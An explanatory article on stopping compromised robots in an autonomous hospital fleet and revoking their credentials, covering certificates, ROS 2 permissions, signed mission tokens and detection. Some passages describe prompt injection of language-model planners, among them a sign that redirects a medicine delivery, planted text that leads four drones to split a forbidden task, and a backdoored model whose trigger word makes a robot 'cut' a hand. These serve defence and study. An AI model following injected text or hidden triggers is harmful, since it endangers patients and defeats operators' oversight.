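# Overriding robots in an autonomous fleet and revoking their permissions after a compromise

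## What a supervisor can take away from a robot

A fleet of autonomous robots is a group of mobile machines that find their own way around a site while central software, the fleet manager, assigns their work. Factories use them to move parts, and hospitals use them to move medicines, specimens and surgical instruments. Each robot carries credentials, which are signed data or secrets that it presents to get through doors and have its messages accepted. People outside the field would call these clearance codes.

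A robot is compromised when someone other than its owner controls its software, keys, model or sensor input. The operator (the person who supervises the fleet) then has to stop the robot with an override, a command that takes precedence over its own software's decisions. The operator also has to shut the robot out by revoking its credentials, which means declaring them invalid before they expire. Both actions are disruptive if the alarm is false. For example, a hospital robot stopped for no reason may delay a blood sample.

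### The parts of a fleet

VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) shows the division of labour most clearly. VDA, the German car industry's association, publishes it as an open, voluntary specification for connecting robots from different makers to one fleet manager. The robot works out where it is, drives its route, carries out actions such as picking up a load, and continuously reports its status. The fleet manager assigns orders, resolves blockages, sends robots to charge, and communicates with doors, gates and lifts. It also releases each route in stretches, and a robot must stop at the end of the released stretch unless it has received another. The operator supplies the routes, the stations and each robot's physical data beforehand.

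Some sites also use a central system to rank tasks, which makes taking a job away from a robot routine. Changi General Hospital in Singapore describes one that runs alongside the vendors' own fleet managers and lets an urgent pharmacy delivery override a drinks delivery.

A separate safety controller sits beneath the navigation software. *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) discusses the MiR-100, a transport robot whose laser scanners feed a small dedicated industrial computer, the safety PLC, which cuts power to the motors when an object comes too close. The EU's Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026) will soon require the control system of an autonomous mobile machine to perform its safety functions by itself, even while a remote supervisor is ordering actions. The supervisor will only be able to stop the machine remotely, start it, or move it to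 a safe position and a safe state. If the supervisory function is inactive, the machine must not be able to operate. Machines lawfully on the market before 20 January 2027 stay under the older directive, according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, so fleets will probably mix machines covered by the old and new rules for years.

A supervisor can also take away a robot's access to building facilities such as lifts. Open-RMF, an open-source framework through which several robot fleets share lifts, doors and corridors, places an adapter in front of each lift. The Open Source Robotics Foundation's *Lifts (i.e. Elevators)* explains that the adapter relays a request only if it is appropriate, and negates any request that reaches the lift's driver software by another path.

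The running example is an invented hospital, and all its figures are illustrative. It has 40 delivery robots, each working 20 hours a day with a top speed of 1.5 m/s, and its lifts and doors open for them on request. This fleet is large and fast by the standards of the research literature. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) simulated one, two and four robots at 0.9 m/s, using 33,079 transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg. In the example, an intruder takes control of robot 17.

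### Keys, signatures and certificates

Robot 17 proves its identity to a lift controller using public-key cryptography. It holds two mathematically linked keys, which are in effect very large numbers. The private key stays on the robot, while the public key can be shared with anyone. The robot uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Forging a signature without the private key is infeasible in practice, and so is working out the private key from the public one.

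An intruder can also generate a key pair and claim that the public key belongs to robot 17. Certificates defeat this by binding each robot's identity to its public key. A certificate authority (CA), whose signature the whole fleet accepts, signs each certificate. The lift controller needs to store only the CA's own certificate in advance to check the certificate of any robot, including a newly delivered one.

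Certificates are public, so a robot that presents one must also prove that it holds the matching private key. *SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works in ROS 2, a widely used set of open-source robot software, where the two parties authenticate each other by challenge and response. In outline, one side sends a fresh random value and the other returns it signed. An eavesdropper who recorded an earlier reply can't reuse it, because the value changes each time.

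Proof of identity shows which robot is at the lift. A separate signed permission file states what that robot may do, including whether it may use the lift. ROS 2 allows one certificate authority (CA) for identities and another for permissions, although its tools create a single CA for both by default. An exercise in ROS 2's *Understanding the security keystore* shows how strictly ROS 2 checks permission files. The reader adds a space or a blank line to one program's signed file, and with security enforced that program no longer starts. A second program, whose file is intact, starts as usual.

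A valid signature shows only that the sender holds the private key, so an intruder who copies robot 17's key passes every check just described. The CA also cannot withdraw its signature from a certificate it has issued, and that signature still verifies after the CA revokes the certificate. Revocation therefore depends on informing whoever checks the certificate, for example through a revocation list, a signed list of credentials to reject.

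The CA's private key needs more protection than any robot's. According to the ROS 2 documentation, anyone who obtains it can change the fleet's policies and add new participants. Robots do not need it to run, so the owner can keep it offline.

### Four things to withdraw

The operator can withdraw robot 17's current task, a permission, its identity, or its power to move.

The task is the easiest thing to take away from a robot, and losing it hinders an intruder the least. Under the VDA specification, the fleet manager sends a cancelOrder command and the robot stops as soon as it can. A robot that follows fixed lines may have to continue to the next feasible point on its route, and a robot finishes any action it cannot interrupt. It is then idle and ready for new orders, and it keeps all its permissions. VDA calls cancellation unreliable because the command travels over a wireless network.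 The specification uses best-effort delivery for such commands, so the messaging layer does not resend any that are lost.

A permission covers something more specific, such as a zone, a corridor or a lift, so an operator who only suspects a compromise could bar robot 17 from the pharmacy and let it keep delivering linen. In the VDA scheme, a robot requests the use of a restricted area, and the fleet manager grants it, sometimes until a set time, and can revoke the grant later. If the grant lapses while the robot is steering around an obstacle, the robot either returns to its prescribed line the way it came or stops and waits for a person. A compromised robot may do neither, because its own software controls the response. A lift controller is a better place to enforce a refusal because it is outside the robot. TRL-RMF's *Lift and Doors Integration* describes a library where staff can turn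 a key at the lift to make it ignore every request from the fleet system to switch into robot mode.

Withdrawing a robot's identity has a broader effect, because once the machines that check certificates reject robot 17's certificate, any permission tied to that identity also stops working. The ROS 2 guidance for a lost or stolen key is to revoke it and create a new identity. VDA's updateCertificate command replaces a robot's keys by making it download and activate new ones, but it does not invalidate any copy of the old key that an intruder holds.

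The physical capability a supervisor can take away is the robot's power to move. The safety controller or an emergency stop can cut it. VDA distinguishes a stop that someone must acknowledge at the robot itself from a facility-wide stop that staff can acknowledge remotely. This difference matters a lot for a robot under suspicion, because with the first kind someone has to go to the robot before it moves again. A robot without motor power may still have a running computer, a working radio and valid keys.

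### Why an operator needs both override and revocation

A supervisor can override a robot by cancelling its task or cutting its motor power, which affects what the robot physically does. Revoking a permission or the robot's identity changes what everyone else will accept from it.

Suppose the operator only stops robot 17, leaving it in a third-floor corridor. The intruder, who has copied its private key, can connect another computer to the network as robot 17 and request the lift. The lift controller checks the certificate and the signature, both of which are valid, and sends the lift. If the stop only cancelled the robot's current order, the robot in the corridor will also accept a new one.

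If the operator instead only revokes robot 17's permissions, doors stay shut for it, but in an open corridor there may be no door between it and a patient. Revocation can also block the stop command. Robots in the VDA scheme typically use their certificates to connect to the message broker, the server that passes messages between them and the fleet manager. If the broker drops robot 17 because its certificate is no longer valid, a stop command sent through the broker can't reach it. Under the specification, a disconnected robot keeps its order and drives on to the end of the released stretch, and a compromised robot might not stop even there. The operator should therefore send the stop command before revoking the certificate, or send it over a channel that doesn't depend on that certificate.

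Where a robot is when it loses its permissions also matters. If revocation takes effect while robot 17 is inside a lift, the robot may be unable to request the door and will block the car, which could disrupt other robots' deliveries as well as its own. In one scenario that Siwek and Świetlicka simulated, with human porters only, raising lift capacity from two units to four cut late deliveries from 55.11 percent to 3.18 percent. Those figures depend heavily on the assumed staffing, but they suggest how much losing a single lift can delay deliveries in a busy hospital.

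Overrides are also least dependable on a compromised robot, the kind that needs them most. Zhu and colleagues recount a demonstration attack on the MiR-100. The robot hosted its own Wi-Fi network with a default password, and nothing separated that network from the safety PLC, whose default password the integrator had also left in place. An attacker could download the safety program, make the scanner inputs useless and load it back. The robot, which can carry up to 250 kg, would then still detect obstacles but no longer stop for them. The attacker could disable the emergency stop the same way. The manufacturer had fixed the flaw by 2021, and one model is weak evidence about today's robots in general. Still, the attack is a reason to have machines that the intruder does not control refuse the compromised robot's requests.

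### Exposure time

Measuring a defence by time is an old idea in computer security, associated with *Time-based security explained* (Schwartau, 1998). The approach compares the time an attacker needs with the time the defender takes to detect the attack and react. For a fleet, the useful measure is exposure time, which has four parts. It starts when the robot is compromised, well before the alarm, and ends when the robot can do no further harm.

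Detection lasts until someone or something raises an alarm. Decision lasts until the operator or a supervisory program commits to act. Delivery is the time the command takes to reach the place where it must work, which can be very long if a message is lost. One remedy is a heartbeat, a regular message whose absence triggers a fixed response. Enforcement is the time from the command's arrival to its effect. This is the braking time for a stop, while for a revocation it includes any time that a session, or open connection, continues after the credential used to open it becomes invalid.

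After the decision, stopping and revoking proceed side by side, and exposure ends only when the slower of them has finished:

exposure = detection + decision + the larger of (delivery + enforcement of the stop) and (delivery + enforcement of the revocation)

These figures for robot 17 are invented and assume that lift controllers check for revocations once a minute and that an open session can last ten minutes.

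| | Stopping the robot | Revoking its credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 120 s | 120 s |
| Decision | 30 s | 30 s |
| Delivery | 1 s | 60 s |
| Enforcement | 2 s | 600 s |
| Total | 153 s | 810 s |

At top speed, robot 17 could cover about 230 metres before it stops. Halving the detection time would save a minute in both columns, while better brakes that halved the stopping time would save one second.

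Decision is the only part a careful operator might want to lengthen. Halting all 40 robots for ten minutes loses 400 robot-minutes, nearly seven hours of work, while halting robot 17 alone loses ten minutes, so spending half a minute making sure which robot is at fault can save work overall. Nobody can do much during the incident to shorten the 660 seconds of delivery and enforcement in the right-hand column, because they depend on two choices made when setting up the fleet: how long a session may last and how often a lift checks for revoked credentials.

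## Issuing permissions that can be withdrawn

An operator can withdraw only what the owner issued separately. If all 40 robots in the example hospital shared one certificate, revoking it to shut out robot 17 would shut out the other 39 too. If robot 17 had its own certificate but that certificate alone opened every door, the operator couldn't bar it from the pharmacy without barring it from everywhere. So before any incident, the owner should give each robot its own identity and keep its permissions in separate documents. Each permission should be narrow, carry an expiry date, and name the one robot, and ideally the one mission, it is for.

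### The Shark vacuum flaw

In July 2026 a security researcher who publishes as tokay0 disclosed a flaw in Shark's internet-connected robot vacuums. Each vacuum presents a certificate to a cloud service, which passes commands to it. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) explains that each vacuum should have had a private inbox on that service. The service's rules were so broad that anyone holding a certificate taken from one vacuum could also send commands to other vacuums' inboxes, and then reach stored home maps, Wi-Fi passwords and, on some models, a live camera.

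According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, tokay0 tried this only on vacuums he had bought. He also watched one Amazon cloud region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers. Replies from 673,816 of those devices suggested that they supported remote commands. Some of these may not have been vulnerable, and tokay0 wrote that the number of affected devices was hard to estimate. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) reports no public evidence that anyone used the flaw against customers.

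The maker, SharkNinja, has said little except that it "completely addressed the identified vulnerability". *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes Edwin Shuttleworth of the security firm Finite State, whose diagnosis is the clearest: the certificates correctly proved which vacuum was connecting, but the cloud service did not restrict that vacuum to its own data. Separate identities were therefore not enough, because revoking the stolen certificate would have shut out only one intruder. Anyone who took apart another vacuum with the same broad permissions would have had the same access.

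Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) notes that the fix was a change to the cloud rules, so owners had nothing to install. It still took 141 days, from tokay0's report on 1 March to 20 July. Before a hospital switches on its first robot, it can write the narrower rule once for the whole fleet: a robot may send and receive messages only under its own name, which the server reads from the certificate and not from the message.

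### How ROS 2 stores permissions

ROS 2 keeps its rules in a directory called the keystore, which holds a set of enclaves along with the certificate authority's certificates and keys. An enclave is a group of programs that share one key and one set of permissions. According to ROS 2's documentation, each enclave needs six files. Its private key, certificate and signed permission file belong to it alone. The whole system shares the other three, which are the identity authority's certificate, the permissions authority's certificate and a signed governance file.

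The governance file sets general rules, such as how to treat a program that can't authenticate itself and whether to encrypt the messages programs use to find each other. It also sets the default rules for access to topics, the named channels that programs publish messages to or subscribe to. The permission file lists the topics that one enclave may use. An editable draft can be stored beside the signed version, but ROS 2 reads only the signed one.

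The simplest arrangement puts all of a robot's programs in one enclave. On robot 17, the program that draws the map on the robot's screen would then have the same rights as the program that calls lifts. Separate enclaves mean more files to maintain, but an attacker who exploited a flaw in the screen program would no longer gain the right to call lifts.

ROS 2's tools can also draft a policy by inspecting a running system, as *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) describes. This saves a lot of work, but the draft reflects whatever the robot was doing at the time. It would give permanent rights to a diagnostic program that a technician left running, and might give none to a program that runs only during a fire alarm. Someone who knows the robot's duties should read the draft before anyone signs it.

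Even a well-written policy controls only who may send a message. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that ROS 2's protections don't verify that a message's data matches the robot's physical state. Robot 17 needs permission to report its position, and an intruder can use that permission to report a false position.

### Why separate authorities should sign

There is a good case for separate identity and permissions authorities in a fleet whose operator expects to withdraw permissions, although the ROS 2 documentation says most systems don't need them. The owner needs the identity key only when a robot arrives or needs a new certificate, so that key can stay in a safe. The permissions key is more exposed because the owner has to sign every change in a robot's duties with it, perhaps daily. If one key does both jobs, the key in daily use can also be used to admit new robots to the fleet.

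Using separate keys for identity and permissions limits the damage if one is stolen. Someone who steals only the permissions key can widen a robot's rights but still needs a valid identity to use them. Someone who steals only the identity key can impersonate an existing robot and use its existing permissions, but can't grant it new ones. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) describes a similar split for military vehicles, where the certificate authority vouches for identity and the commander for authority.

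The same reasoning applies to staff. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends basing each role's permissions on their physical consequences, so that an engineer may upload a new controller but not approve its deployment. In the hospital, the engineer who drafts robot 17's permissions should not also sign them. The night operator could be allowed to withdraw permissions but not grant them.

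Keys can also leak while the owner is creating them. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes a 2025 demonstration in which tampered copies of ROS 2's security tools sent keys over the network while creating a keystore. Creating the keys on a signing computer with no network connection would have blocked that route.

### Where ROS 2 permissions are too coarse

*Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi, 2025) studies systems in which programs from several parties run side by side. Such systems are common. Of the 54 open-source ROS 2 projects in the paper's sample, 45 used packages from outside developers. A hospital with robots from two makers would also be running programs from different parties.

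They found that ROS 2 permissions cover whole topics, so a program with access to a topic can use all of it, and a subscriber can't verify which program published a message. One of their tests simulated an Open-RMF office with two doors, where a delivery robot had permission to enter private rooms and a cleaning robot did not. The researchers, controlling the cleaning robot, still got it to open a door, partly because the sender's name in a door request is only text. In the hospital, if all doors share one request topic, robot 17's permission to request the linen store door also lets it request the pharmacy door. The owner could give each zone its own topic, or have the door controller check a signature on each request. Xia and colleagues favour authenticating individual messages.

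Another weakness is that ROS 2 matches an enclave to programs by name, so a copy of robot 17's enclave files works on another robot if the program there uses the right name. The expiry date also can't be changed once the enclave exists. Xia and colleagues propose tying each enclave to a specific program. Keeping the private key in a chip that signs with it but never releases it would also help, because an intruder could then use the key only while controlling robot 17.

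Restricting a topic also doesn't protect its data if a program republishes it on an open one. In Autoware, an open-source package for self-driving cars, Xia and colleagues found details of hardware faults from a restricted topic on an open topic meant for display. Older robots that run ROS 1 create a similar gap, because ROS 1 has no access control and a bridge to ROS 2 can carry unauthorised messages into a protected system. An owner who needs such a bridge should treat every topic that crosses it as open.

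Xia and colleagues ran their experiments on a server, mostly in simulation, and the attacks assume that the intruder already controls a program in the system, as is the case with robot 17. The ROS 2 developers acknowledged the reported problems. Some defences, such as inspecting outside packages before installing them, need no change to ROS 2. Xia and colleagues built a tool that reads a package's source code and lists the topics it will create, which reveals name clashes. It found 92.6 percent of 539 topics they had identified by hand.

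### A permission for one mission

A ROS 2 permission file can let robot 17 send door requests, but it has no entry for which medicine goes to which ward. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a signed mission token that specifies this. The token is for robots that plan with a large language model, which might treat a printed notice as a new order. In the paper's example, a robot has to take medicine to Nurse Station 101 and reads a sign redirecting deliveries to Station 103. Driving to Station 103 is safe, but no one with authority has asked for it.

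The token has 13 fields. The values for robot 17 are invented.

| Field | What it sets | Robot 17's value |
|---|---|---|
| Mission identifier | Which mission this is | M-2041 |
| Robot identifier | The only robot that may use the token | Robot 17 |
| Issuer | Who authorised the mission | Pharmacy dispatch |
| Task | A description for people to read | Take box P-88 to ward 3B |
| Actions | What the robot may do | Drive, call a lift, request a door, release the box |
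| Objects | What it may carry or handle | Box P-88 |
| Regions | Where it may go | Pharmacy hatch, service corridors, lifts A and B, ward 3B |
| Limits | Numerical bounds | 1.0 m/s, one delivery |
| Guards | Conditions that must hold first | Release the box only at ward 3B |
| Expiry | When the token stops working | 14:30 today |
| Nonce | A value used once, to prevent reuse | A random number |
| Risk policy | How many approvals an action needs | One for corridors, two for the controlled-drugs room |
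| Version | Which version of the format applies | 1 |

The operator confirms these fields, and software turns them into a fixed sequence of bytes. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of that sequence, and signs it:

signature = Sign(private key, H(tag ‖ Encode(M)))

M is the mission, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The tag labels the data as a robot mission, so no one can pass off a signature made for some other document as one for a mission.

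A program called the authorisation gate then checks every action before the robot carries it out. It starts with the signer's certificate and the signature. Next it rejects a mission that is malformed or expired, or that its registry (a stored record of missions) shows as completed or revoked. It compares the robot identifier with the robot's own identity, and only then checks whether the mission allows this action in the robot's current state. Finally it checks the approvals, and asks for more if some are missing. An independent safety gate also has to accept the action, so the rule for executing action a in state s at time t is:

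execute a only if a ∈ Π(s, t) and S(s, a) = 1

Π(s, t) is the set of actions that the mission allows at that moment, and S is 1 when the action passes the safety gate.

To withdraw the mission, the operator marks it as revoked in the registry, and the gate rejects the next action. Robot 17 keeps its identity and its other permissions. Changing the destination requires a newly signed version of the mission, and text captured by the robot's camera can never substitute for one.

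Such narrow permission reduces the robot's autonomy somewhat. If the mission names one corridor and a bed blocks it, robot 17 has to wait for a new signature. The signer can reduce these delays by listing alternatives in advance, such as a second corridor. The design also allows a small set of emergency actions under a separate policy, including stopping, returning to a marked safe position and calling for help. Without these, revoking a mission could leave the robot unable to get out of the way.

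### What AuthGuard-R guarantees

Chepuri and Srivastava's main theorem limits an attacker's chance of getting an unauthorised action past the gate:

P(bypass) ≤ P(forged signature) + P(hash collision)

If the gate accepts a mission that no one signed, the attacker either forged a signature or found a hash collision, meaning two different missions with the same fingerprint, and reused the signature from one on the other. Both are infeasible with modern methods. If the operator did sign the mission, an action outside it can pass only if the gate checks actions incorrectly, and the theorem assumes that it checks them correctly.

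Other results depend on assumptions that an owner can test. No one can reuse a finished mission as long as the registry keeps its record of that mission, so restoring an old backup after a crash could make a finished mission usable again. Another robot can't use robot 17's token, provided each robot reads its own identity from a trusted local source and not from a name sent over the network. If an action needs a set number of approvals, an attacker with fewer approval keys can't authorise it.

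For a compromised robot, the most important assumption in the proofs is that the attacker may control the language model and everything it reads, but not the gate, its clock, its registry, the position estimate or the motor controller. An intruder with full control of robot 17's main computer could switch off a gate running on it, so the gate belongs on separate hardware between the planner and the motors. For lifts and doors, the owner can more easily run the check in the lift or door controller.

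The gate also enforces the mission as written, including any mistakes. During testing, it allowed a robot to return to base because the mission omitted the intended condition that the battery be low. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

In 240 attempts to mislead two language models, 120 on each, Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action 23 times and Qwen2.5 7B did so 86 times. The gate rejected all 109 actions. These are good results for blocking, and the gap between the models is a strong reason not to rely on the planner to check its own actions. The evidence on false refusals, which matter just as much to a hospital, is much thinner. The gate accepted all seven legitimate actions in the test, but even if those were a random sample, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 35 percent at 95 percent confidence. Chepuri and Srivastava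 have not yet run the gate with ROS 2 or in a full simulator.

### The permissions robot 17 should hold

Robot 17 needs some standing permissions for everyday work and a mission token for anything sensitive. Where possible, a machine other than robot 17 should enforce both.

| Subject | What robot 17 may do | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Use one certificate of its own, with the private key in a chip | Every machine that checks certificates |
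| Fleet messages | Send its own status and receive its own orders | Message broker |
| Lifts | Call lifts A and B for itself | Lift controller |
| Ordinary doors | Request the service corridors and linen store | Door controllers |
| Pharmacy hatch | Request it only with a current mission token | Door controller |
| Cargo | Release a box only at the destination in the token | Separate lock controller |
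| Other robots | Nothing | Message broker |
| Signing keys and fleet policy | Nothing | Keys kept off the robot |

With these permissions, an intruder on robot 17 could still send false status reports, call two lifts and enter the linen store. The intruder couldn't command the other 39 robots, and would need a current token to open the pharmacy hatch.

The drawback is the number of signatures. If each robot does three missions an hour for 20 hours, the fleet needs 2,400 tokens a day, and at 20 seconds each, a person would spend more than 13 hours confirming them. AuthGuard-R allows a hospital's task-management software to sign instead, so staff would need to confirm only the riskier missions, such as those carrying controlled drugs. The software's signing key would need almost as much protection as the certificate authority's, because anyone who stole it could issue valid routine missions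 to any robot in the fleet.

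## Recognising a compromised robot

Narrow permissions limit the damage an intruder on robot 17 can do, but the operator has to notice the intruder before withdrawing any permissions. The right response also depends on what the intruder controls, because revoking robot 17's certificate shuts out someone who has copied its key but does almost nothing about someone shining a laser into its scanner.

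### Four kinds of compromise

| What the intruder controls | Evidence | Does revoking credentials help? |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | One identity connects from two places, while the robot itself works normally | Yes, though the robot then needs a new key |
| The robot's computer | Altered software, odd requests, movement that doesn't match its orders | Partly: doors and lifts refuse the robot, but it can still move |
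| The AI model | Often none until a particular input sets off a harmful plan | Partly: the robot loses access, but others with the same model have the same fault |
| Sensor input | Sensors disagree with each other or with the building's records | Hardly: the robot's keys and software are sound |

One attack can involve several of these. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two flaws that the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed in August 2026. Either one gives an attacker full control of the computer that handles the robot's walking. One works from a nearby position on the network, and the other starts over Bluetooth.

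The Bluetooth route also relied on another robot's keys, which Unitree's cloud service gave to anyone with a valid account without checking that the account owned the robot. Evidence of such a theft would be in the cloud service's logs, so an owner who examined only the robot could miss it. Unitree fixed the ownership check in July, which blocks the route as Laflamme demonstrated it. However, The Hacker News could not confirm any firmware version that fixes the flaws on the robot itself. Until one exists, a G1 may have the same weaknesses even after its owner revokes its keys and issues new ones.

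Some makers do not give each robot its own key. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* lists a unique key for each Boston Dynamics Spot, but keys hard-coded across the fleet for several Unitree models.

*AI Robots Fall Prey to Trigger Words* (gHale, 2026) describes a demonstration by Binghamton University researchers of a robot that planned with a tampered language model. The robot was told to cut up a plastic apple, but when the request contained a planted trigger word, it "cut" a model hand instead. It worked normally without the word, so months of good behaviour would not have shown that the model was safe. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, points out that many robotics companies don't train their own models and may use a third party's. If the hospital installed a tampered model on all 40 robots, revoking robot 17's certificate would leave 39 others with the same fault.

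False sensor input can be just as hard to spot. The quadruped survey cites an attack on lidar, the laser scanning many robots use to detect obstacles, that removed 90 percent of an obstacle's points 92.7 percent of the time. Even a well-placed mirror can hide an object. Combining lidar with a camera cut the success rate of simple attacks to below 5 percent, but more sophisticated ones still worked. The survey warns that many such figures come from fewer than 50 trials.

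### Network and command logs

Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets*, tested attacks on a real robot, a small wheeled machine that received 50 speed commands a second over Wi-Fi. Attacks that flooded the link with traffic made the robot swerve or stop, but were easy to detect. One flood raised the variation in packet timing from about 0.5 ms to between 3 and 10 ms.

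A quieter attack placed a computer between the controller and the robot and changed the speed commands on the way. Packet timing and losses stayed close to normal. To expose the interception, the researchers made the controller shift each command's timing by a small random amount drawn from a normal distribution. The robot then calculated the kurtosis of the gaps between commands, which measures how heavily extreme values feature:

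K = mean of (gap − average gap)⁴ ÷ [mean of (gap − average gap)²]²

A normal distribution has a K of 3. Relaying the commands through the attacker's computer pushed K below 2.0 or above 4.5. The check caught all 20 attacks and passed 19 of 20 normal runs. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.1 to 25 percent. A simpler check, which compared the network's address table with a stored copy, also caught the interception in all 10 trials.

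The timing check suits robots that someone drives remotely. It needs 250 commands, which took five seconds in this test. A fleet manager might take hours to send that many to robot 17, because each command covers a whole stretch of route. Signed messages would work better for the hospital, because an altered command would fail the signature check.

If an intruder is running robot 17's own computer, the robot's orders still arrive intact, so the useful evidence is in what the robot requests. A request for the pharmacy hatch without a current mission token should be refused and should also trigger an alarm. Automatic detection is less mature. *Securing Swarms* (2025) found limited work on intrusion detection for ROS 2, partly because there are few datasets of recorded attacks, and the quadruped survey reports a similar gap for legged robots.

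### Checking movement and plans

The fleet manager can compare robot 17's reported position with its assigned route, but the intruder may be writing those reports. *ViSTR-GP* (2025), a study of attacks on industrial robots, explains that attackers can replay genuine data to hide what a robot is doing. It recommends independent physical evidence, such as energy use or separately measured motion, although this usually needs extra hardware and is sensitive to noise. A hospital already has some of this evidence in its lift logs and door sensors. If robot 17 reports that it is on the third floor just after the lift log shows it getting out on the first, someone should go and check where it is.

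If a robot plans with a language model, software can check the plan before the robot moves. The Binghamton team's detector, PROTEA, uses another language model as a judge. It first filters out objects that the plan doesn't involve, then judges one action at a time and updates a record of where the remaining objects are. This helps when no single action looks harmful. In gHale's example, a robot puts someone's medicine in a cardboard box and a few steps later puts the box in the bin.

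Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) tested PROTEA on simulated household tasks. They took 750 harmless plans and inserted harmful behaviour into some, sometimes scattering it among ordinary steps. The table compares PROTEA with a single reading of the whole plan. Precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged.

| Judge | Precision, single reading | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, single reading | Recall, PROTEA |
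|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 80.7% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 75.4% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 68.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% |

For these judges, PROTEA was worse than the simple method. It caught about as many harmful plans but raised far more false alarms, because it led the judges to flag ordinary actions such as walking towards a bin. Weaker judges did benefit. Phi-4 caught only 50.7 percent of harmful plans in a single reading and substantially more with PROTEA, even among the hardest plans. An owner should therefore test both methods with the chosen judge. All six judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

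The researchers inserted the harmful actions themselves, so these figures don't directly measure how well PROTEA catches a model with a planted trigger. The method also assumes that the judge is trustworthy. A hospital that bought its planner and judge from the same supplier would have less reason to assume this.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is a signed report of which software a robot is running. Typically, each program that loads during start-up computes a hash of the next one and stores it in a security chip. A server called the verifier sends a fresh random value, and the chip signs this value together with the stored hashes. The verifier then compares the hashes with those of approved software. On the robot that Gonzales and colleagues tested, the check added 314 ms to start-up time, which would be a negligible delay for a delivery robot.

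*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), which covers small drones, lists several ways to defeat attestation. An attacker might bypass the start-up checks, replay an old report or compromise the verifier. The random value protects against replay, but the verifier has to be secured separately. The owner also has to update the list of approved hashes with each software release, or uncompromised robots will fail the check.

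A start-up report can also be out of date. One of the G1 flaws is a buffer overflow, in which oversized input makes a running program execute an attacker's instructions. This can happen without changing any stored file, so a robot attacked at noon could still have a clean report from that morning. *Computing on the Fly* (2026) describes drones that repeat the check during flight, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a scheme called SEDA for checking an entire swarm. Repeating the check keeps the report more current, but a check that covers only stored files will still miss an attack that happens only in memory.

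*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system for high-performance computers that attests whether an AI agent's observed actions fit its authorised job. A hospital could similarly compare robot 17's actions with its mission token.

Attestation is most useful for detecting that an attacker has taken over a robot's computer. It does little to detect false sensor input, which leaves the software unchanged, or a model that already contained a trigger when the owner approved its hash. A clean report is therefore not enough to clear a suspected robot.

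### Evidence from the rest of the fleet

Sometimes no single robot appears to be doing anything wrong. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated surveillance mission in which planted text led four robots to divide a forbidden task between them. One collected the coordinates of a protected site, another took images, and the other two gathered details of its communications and access routes. Each robot stayed within its limits, and its own monitor reported no violation. A monitor that combined the four robots' actions detected the violation and identified all four. Similarly, several robots in the hospital might each carry a permitted amount of a controlled drug to the same unauthorised place.

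The monitor also detects lost reports from gaps in the message numbering, and then changes "no violation" to "unknown". When the researchers disrupted communications, their monitor gave no false all-clears, while a simpler central monitor did. However, their main model assumes that a robot may stop reporting but won't send false reports about its actions. An intruder running robot 17's computer could send false reports, so the operator also needs observations from other robots.

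### Turning reports into a verdict

Trust scores are one way to combine such observations, and recent work on road vehicles gives unusually detailed results. In *IPEK* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026), simulated vehicles warn one another about hazards such as accidents. A vehicle that can observe the place itself compares the warnings with what it detects, and rates each sender from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5. If T is the current rating, the updates are:

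- after a correct report, T becomes T + α(1 − T)
- after a false report, T becomes (1 − β)T

Both rates increase with the importance of the event, and β is always larger than α when both vehicles have a clear view. For the most critical events, α is 0.135 and β is 0.668. A vehicle rated 0.8 that lies once about such an event drops to 0.265 and then needs 43 correct reports about trivial events to recover. This makes it hard for a vehicle to build a good reputation by reporting potholes correctly and then use it to lie about a serious accident.

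A central authority combines the ratings every 50 seconds, giving each a weight w equal to the rater's own trust score multiplied by its credibility. A vehicle loses credibility when its ratings repeatedly differ from the median of all ratings. On its own, a rating r contributes a score of ½ + w(r − ½), so a rater with little credibility can hardly change anyone's score. Contradictory ratings increase the uncertainty without forcing a verdict.

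The authority revokes a vehicle only after its combined score has stayed below 0.39 for three consecutive rounds. Rounds are 50 seconds apart, so the minimum delay from the first low round to revocation is 100 seconds. In tests with up to 25 percent attackers, the average delay ranged from 178 to 445 seconds, and IPEK caught 89 to 100 percent of attackers and wrongly revoked 0.9 to 15.5 percent of honest vehicles. In one test, revoking after a single low round cut the average delay from 251 to 137 seconds but raised false revocations from 7.8 to 21.4 percent.

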